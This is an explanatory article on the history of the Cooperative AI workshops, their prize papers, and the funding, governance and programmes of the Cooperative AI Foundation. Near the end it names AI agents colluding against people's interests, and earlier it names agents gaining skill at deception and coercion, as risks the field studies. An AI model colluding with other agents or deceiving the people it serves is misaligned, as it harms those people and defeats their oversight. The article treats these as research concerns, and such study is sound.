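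Bob was good at working out the goal. On the first test set, 85% of the items he inferred were correct, and he identified 96% of the items in the goal. When he saw only the final state of the room, these figures fell to 79% and 75%. In the helping stage, methods that planned ahead did best. When the researchers gave Bob a random goal, he often undid Alice's work, and the two were in conflict in 40% of episodes.

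Puig and colleagues concluded that a helper should keep revising its idea of the goal while it works, which is close to Shah's argument for assistance. *NOPA* (2023) introduced a new version of the test in which the helper does this. The original appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021, and the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) still calls it an important benchmark.

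### The 2021 prizes and the missing middle

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, which won one of the 2021 prizes, is similar to these two papers. In it, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues asked how an agent should act so that its partner's responses quickly reveal their shared goal. They showed that the agent can learn the goal efficiently when its behaviour has enough influence on what happens next.

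Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues studied people trying to beat a video game. Each participant had two lives and could leave a written message for the next player. Later players got further, and progress over generations of players resembled that of one person with unlimited lives.

The remaining two papers were mathematical. Washim Uddin Mondal and colleagues proved that planners can approximate a large cooperative population with several kinds of agent by tracking the average behaviour of each kind. The approximation improves as the population grows. Luca Carminati and colleagues studied teams whose members hold different private information and face a common opponent, as in bridge. They replaced the team with an imaginary coordinator who sees only public information and tells each member what to do with each possible private hand. This turns the problem into a two-player zero-sum game,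 for which good algorithms already exist.

None of the eight prize papers was mainly about mixed motives, so they were a poor match for what Dafoe and colleagues had asked for. Carminati's team games come closest formally, but they combine pure common interest within the team with pure conflict outside it. The prizes are only a small sample, and reviewers presumably chose papers for quality, not balance. Common-interest problems may also make it easier to write a convincing short paper, because a single score shows whether a method works. With mixed motives, a higher total score can hide an unfair deal or an agent that others exploit.

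### Papers about conflicting interests

One of the papers closest to the organisers' main concern was *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, by Jonathan Gray, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Noam Brown. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Players need allies to make progress, but allies can betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. The program learned to predict human moves from past games. At each turn, it then searched for an approximate equilibrium among the likely moves of all seven players, assuming that everyone would play like a human after that turn. It ranked in the top 2% of players in anonymous games on a popular website.

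The paper appeared at ICLR in 2021. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played the full game, negotiating with people in written messages. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average. Bakhtin, Brown, Gray and Lerer all worked on it. The earlier program had shown that a machine could do well among potential allies without being able to make promises, so the paper left out much of what the organisers meant by communication and commitment.

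*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, tested commitment on people. Participants played in groups of six, and each began with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds they could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. If the group succeeds, someone who pays a fair share of 20 keeps 20, and someone who pays nothing keeps 40. If nobody pays, each keeps 4 on average.

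Some participants played for themselves. Others chose a simple program to play for them and could not intervene once the game began. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people with programs, and participants wrongly expected the programs to be less generous than people. The researchers suggested that delegation works as a commitment, because a delegator can't give in to temptation halfway through or retaliate in anger. The programs followed fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to agents that can change strategy or take new instructions during the game. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2022.

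That game also has an obvious fair share, which many disputes lack. In *Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues, including Dafoe, argued that without one, even agents that are willing to cooperate can fail to do so. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they choose the same project. Project A pays them 4 and 1, and project B pays them 2 each. An agent that wants the largest total will choose A, while one that wants equal shares will choose B. If each regards the other's choice as cheating and punishes it, both keep getting 0, although either project would be better for both.

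Stastny and colleagues showed that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail in this way. The problem had not shown up in most earlier experiments because they used games with one cooperative outcome that everyone could accept. To address it, they gave agents more than one standard of fairness and let them switch when the other side held firm to a different one. Cooperation rose substantially, but the more standards an agent will accept, the easier it is for a partner to insist on the one that suits the partner best. In the example, a flexible second agent can end up with 1 every time. They found no way to remove this trade-off entirely.

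The paper missing from the foundation's page, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, takes a different approach. Oesterheld and Conitzer, the latter a 2020 organiser, asked whether people who send agents to play for them can agree on new instructions that are certain to leave none of them worse off. They wanted to avoid assumptions about which side would get the better deal. For example, two companies send agents to settle a dispute. If both agents insist on their demands, the companies go to court and each gets a payoff of −4.

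| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 insists** | 3, 1 | −4, −4 |

The companies could agree to use a cheap arbitrator instead of a court, so that each company gets −1 when both agents insist. But this can backfire, because the agents then have less to lose by insisting. Suppose each expects the other to insist with probability *p*. Conceding is worth 2 − *p*, while insisting is worth 3 − 7*p* with the court and 3 − 4*p* with the arbitrator. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, the two options must be worth the same, so *p* is 1/6 with the court and 1/3 with the arbitrator. The agents therefore insist twice as often with the arbitrator, and each company's average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

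The solution is for both companies to use the arbitrator but tell their agents to treat arbitration as if it were worth −4. The agents then face the same numbers as in the original game. If they play it the same way, *p* stays at 1/6 and the average payoff rises to 1.92. Whatever the agents would have done before, each company gets 3 more if both agents insist and the same as before otherwise.

This works even if the companies disagree about what is fair, because it doesn't change the division. A company whose agent would have conceded still gets only 1. But the agents must treat games with the same structure in the same way. Each company also needs to know what the other has told its agent, since a company that secretly told its agent the true cost of arbitration could insist more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding such improvements can be computationally hard in larger games.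 They published the work at a multi-agent systems conference in 2021 and in a journal the following year.

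## How did the workshops lead to a foundation and a research field?

On 4 May 2021, less than five months after the first workshop, six of its nine organisers (Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel) published a commentary in *Nature*. *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* made their case to a general scientific readership and announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to fund the research.

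The workshop, the commentary and the foundation were parts of one project. GovAI, the AI governance centre that Dafoe led, described the workshop in its 2020 annual report as part of the effort that "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called for. The foundation later took over the workshop's web address.

In *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), Larson's department at Waterloo, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, summarised the commentary's argument that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people but understood little about them. Systems that interact quickly with people and one another would soon be common on roads, in financial markets and in security. If they handled those interactions badly, they would fail to deliver their benefits and might seriously damage personal and social relationships. Rohin Shah summarised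 the proposal as a change of goal from building autonomous systems, which researchers typically develop in settings without other agents, to building systems that promote joint action that benefits everyone.

Dafoe and colleagues thought that the skills needed for cooperation were unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If they did, a separate field would matter much less. The foundation's 2026 tests of language models provide mixed evidence, since the agents cooperated little by themselves but well once they could make contracts. The agents may have gained much of the skill they needed from general training but lacked an institution such as contracts.

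### Where the money came from

The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019. The funder became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the reference page *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

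The funder briefly explained its gift in a statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's launch page. It said that it supported research on how to "improve the quality of life of future generations" and that it agreed with the foundation's mission. It did not explain in the statement why it chose cooperation among AI systems over the many other things that might help future generations.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, advised the funder. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says the funder committed the $15 million partly on the group's recommendation. The group tries to prevent what it calls astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on an enormous scale, and was particularly worried that advanced AI systems might fail to reach agreements and end up in conflict. The funder's 2021 statement mentioned neither conflict nor suffering, so it may have had other reasons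 too. But the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* now lists reducing existential risks from conflict among the funder's main aims, with cooperative AI as an example of how to do it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk was interested in the subject before the first workshop. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, published on 8 December 2020, four days before the meeting, it announced that it would "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners" using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It was already advising the funder and talking to universities about founding an academic institute. The funder might therefore have paid for this kind of research even without a workshop. The organisers could offer a published agenda and well-known researchers willing to put their names to it.

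Several people also had roles in more than one of these organizations. Ruairi Donnelly, one of the foundation's five prospective trustees, was president of the funder (Center for Emerging Risk Research, *Transparency*, 2021) and chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Another prospective trustee was Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, received an investment from the same funder, again partly on the group's advice. Three of the group's staff set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a summer fellow at the group, joined them and is now the foundation's research director.

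All these organisations were open about their roles, and such overlaps are common in a small field, but they make the $15 million weak evidence that the first workshop had impressed outsiders. The Center on Long-Term Risk was satisfied with the rigour of its grant recommendations that year, but said it had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network and had not searched systematically.

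### The organisers' later roles

The other three prospective trustees were Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield, so four of the five came from the 2020 organising committee. Amodei and Donnelly are not on the board that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed after Graepel joined in October 2025. The table shows which organisers of the two workshops were on that list.

| Role at the foundation | 2020 organisers | 2021 organisers |
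|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield, Horvitz | none |
| Advisor | Conitzer, Larson | Brown, Foerster, Hughes, Jaques |
| Prospective trustee in 2021, no longer listed | Amodei | none |
| No listed role | Bachrach, Kraus | Bullard |

Ten of the fourteen workshop organisers were trustees or advisors of the foundation. The trustees among them came from the senior committee of 2020, while four of the five younger researchers who ran the second workshop became advisors. The other two trustees were Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Jesse Clifton, who had led research on conflict at the Center on Long-Term Risk and by then worked for the funder.

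Organisers also received the first grants. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation said that its first major grant, of $500,000, would go to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Conitzer leads this laboratory, which develops game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The funder gave it another $3 million directly. The foundation also promised $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was about to join Foerster's new group at Oxford. (Its later list of grants gives the sum as £166,370, or about $220,000 at the exchange rate of the time.)

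Both grants went to groups led by workshop organisers, and the foundation announced them before it was ready to take applications. Conitzer and Foerster were obvious candidates because they already had strong records in the area, but an open competition would have been a better way to find out who else was working on these problems.

The pattern later weakened but did not disappear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list, last updated in December 2024, has twelve grants. Three went to organisers, including the two above and $450,000 for Jaques and Sergey Levine to study negotiation in language models. Two more went to projects led or co-led by Procaccia and Sadigh, who spoke at the 2021 workshop. These five grants account for about 60% of the money. Most of the other seven went to researchers who had neither organised a workshop nor given an invited talk, at universities including Cornell,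 Bonn and Michigan.

### Favouring skills that are hard to misuse

Dafoe and colleagues had left open how to make AI systems better at cooperating without also making them better at deception and coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation took up this problem in its funding policy, under the name *differential progress*. It aims to fund research that advances cooperative skills more than it advances skills that are also useful for harming others. It defines cooperative skills as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of situations.

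Many abilities, such as making believable commitments, serve both purposes. The policy allows research on them because it concerns relative progress. It would favour a project that made agents much better at reaching agreements and slightly better at deceiving over one that improved both skills equally.

It is hard to say how much a project will advance each kind of skill. The foundation admits that nobody has yet fully defined "cooperative intelligence", its term for the skills it wants to promote. In 2023 it gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan of University College London for work on *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other agent learns. The work aimed to guide both agents away from outcomes that are bad for everyone, but an agent that can teach another to cooperate might also be able to teach it to give in. Whether the research passes the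 foundation's test depends on which use is easier, and that may not be clear until the research is done.

The foundation also asks whether someone else would do the research anyway. It prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support.

### Contests, schools and fellowships

At first the foundation intended to keep organising workshops at NeurIPS and other large AI conferences. However, no third Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS appears on its blog or in its list of grants, and the events it supported there in 2023 and 2024 were contests.

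Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the first of these with a grant of $134,175. Entrants submitted agents that had to get along with unfamiliar partners in simulated worlds based on *Melting Pot*, an existing set of tests for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The organisers created new mixed-motive scenarios that required agents to coordinate, bargain, and make and enforce commitments. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, who competed for $10,000 in prizes. It was closer to what Dafoe and colleagues had wanted than most of the workshop papers were, because every entrant had to deal with conflicts of interest.

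The second contest, in 2024, used Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating social situations with language models. It attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025). Ranking the entrants gives each a reason to lower the others' scores, which is awkward in a field that studies cooperation. In July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* carried a post on how to run competitions without such "spiteful incentives".

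The foundation also put money and staff time into training. It started an online seminar series, an annual summer school, a fellowship for doctoral students and an online curriculum, and in 2024 it held a retreat for senior researchers in Santa Cruz, California. At that year's summer school, 74% of attendees said that it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because applicants are already interested in the field and attendees who say they are motivated may not go on to work in it. Tilli said that it was too early to judge the long-term effects of most of the foundation's work.

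Applications for the doctoral fellowship are a better sign of interest. The foundation chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants in the first round and 14 from 240 in the second. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives the increase in applications as 35%, but a rise from 150 to 240 is 60%. Some of the growth may reflect the general boom in research on AI agents, and a fellowship that pays doctoral students would attract applicants in most fields.

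### From cooperation to multi-agent risks

In February 2025 the foundation published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a long report by Hammond and more than 40 co-authors. It sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, their goals differ and they fail to reach an arrangement that would have been better for all of them. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people need them not to.

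Hammond and colleagues then listed seven factors that can make these failures more likely or more serious. Two of them, unequal information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, were familiar from the 2020 agenda. Three others concern large populations of agents:

- network effects, through which errors or harmful behaviour spread from one agent to many;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between trading programs;
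- selection pressures, which arise when training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour.

The last two are emergent agency, in which a group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has, and security weaknesses that exist only because many agents interact.

The co-authors included three organisers of the 2020 workshop (Conitzer, Hadfield and Larson), two from 2021 (Foerster and Hughes) and one of the 2021 speakers, Haghtalab. Clifton and Oesterheld, who had both written workshop papers, also took part. In 2020 the organisers mostly asked how AI could help people and machines cooperate, and treated collusion and coercion as side effects to watch for, but by 2025 many of the same people were writing mainly about harm.

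The Cooperative AI Foundation began its largest effort on these risks on 11 June 2026, when it offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting agents. It announced the offer in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funding body. Google's charitable arm also supported the call. The sum is two-thirds of the foundation's original endowment, though it comes from several funders.

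The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offered up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. Only universities and other non-profit organisations could lead a project. Most groups of agents still work for one person or company, but agents working for different people or companies are beginning to interact online. Their interactions raise the horizontal problem that Dafoe and colleagues had distinguished from alignment. The funders expected companies to solve some of the problems for commercial reasons and wanted to fund work on those that companies would neglect.

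The call covers four research areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments, and methods for overseeing populations of agents. The third area is closest to the 2020 agenda. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce awards in the autumn. By late October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had no post about awards.

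By then the foundation had appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK's AI Security Institute, who would start in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Hadfield, who had helped to open the first workshop and had closed the second, had become chair of the trustees.

### Earlier research on the same problems

When Graepel became a trustee, Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credited him with co-writing two papers that "launched cooperative AI as a field". They did not name the papers, but presumably meant "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and the *Nature* commentary. They did not credit the workshops, perhaps because the announcement was about an author, but the workshops' influence is also hard to separate from that of the papers.

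In its 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners also traced their ideas to much earlier work by Marvin Minsky in 1986, Bernardo Huberman in 1988, and Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995, among others. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" is one of the thirteen works they list. Wooldridge was a panellist at the first workshop, and Kraus, who helped to organise it, had called for an interdisciplinary approach to problems with mixed motives in 1997. The subject was not new to either of them, and researchers on multi-agent systems already had their own conferences.

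A more direct rival is Clifton's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and advanced AI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published at the end of 2019, a year before the first workshop. It covered credible commitments and peaceful bargaining between AI systems, both central to the organisers' programme. Dafoe and colleagues had written their first draft that August, so the two groups may have reached the idea independently. Clifton and Dafoe later co-wrote the paper on normative disagreement at the second workshop.

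The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, arrived at a similar proposal in December 2020. Its short paper "Artificial Intelligence and Cooperation" called for research into how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another.

The claim to have launched a field is therefore too strong if it means that nobody had studied these problems before, but more reasonable if it means that the organisers gave scattered work a common name and agenda, which the Cooperative AI Foundation then backed with grants and training. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation still called cooperative AI "an emerging research field". It also said that AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that even its basic understanding of what cooperative AI means might have to change.
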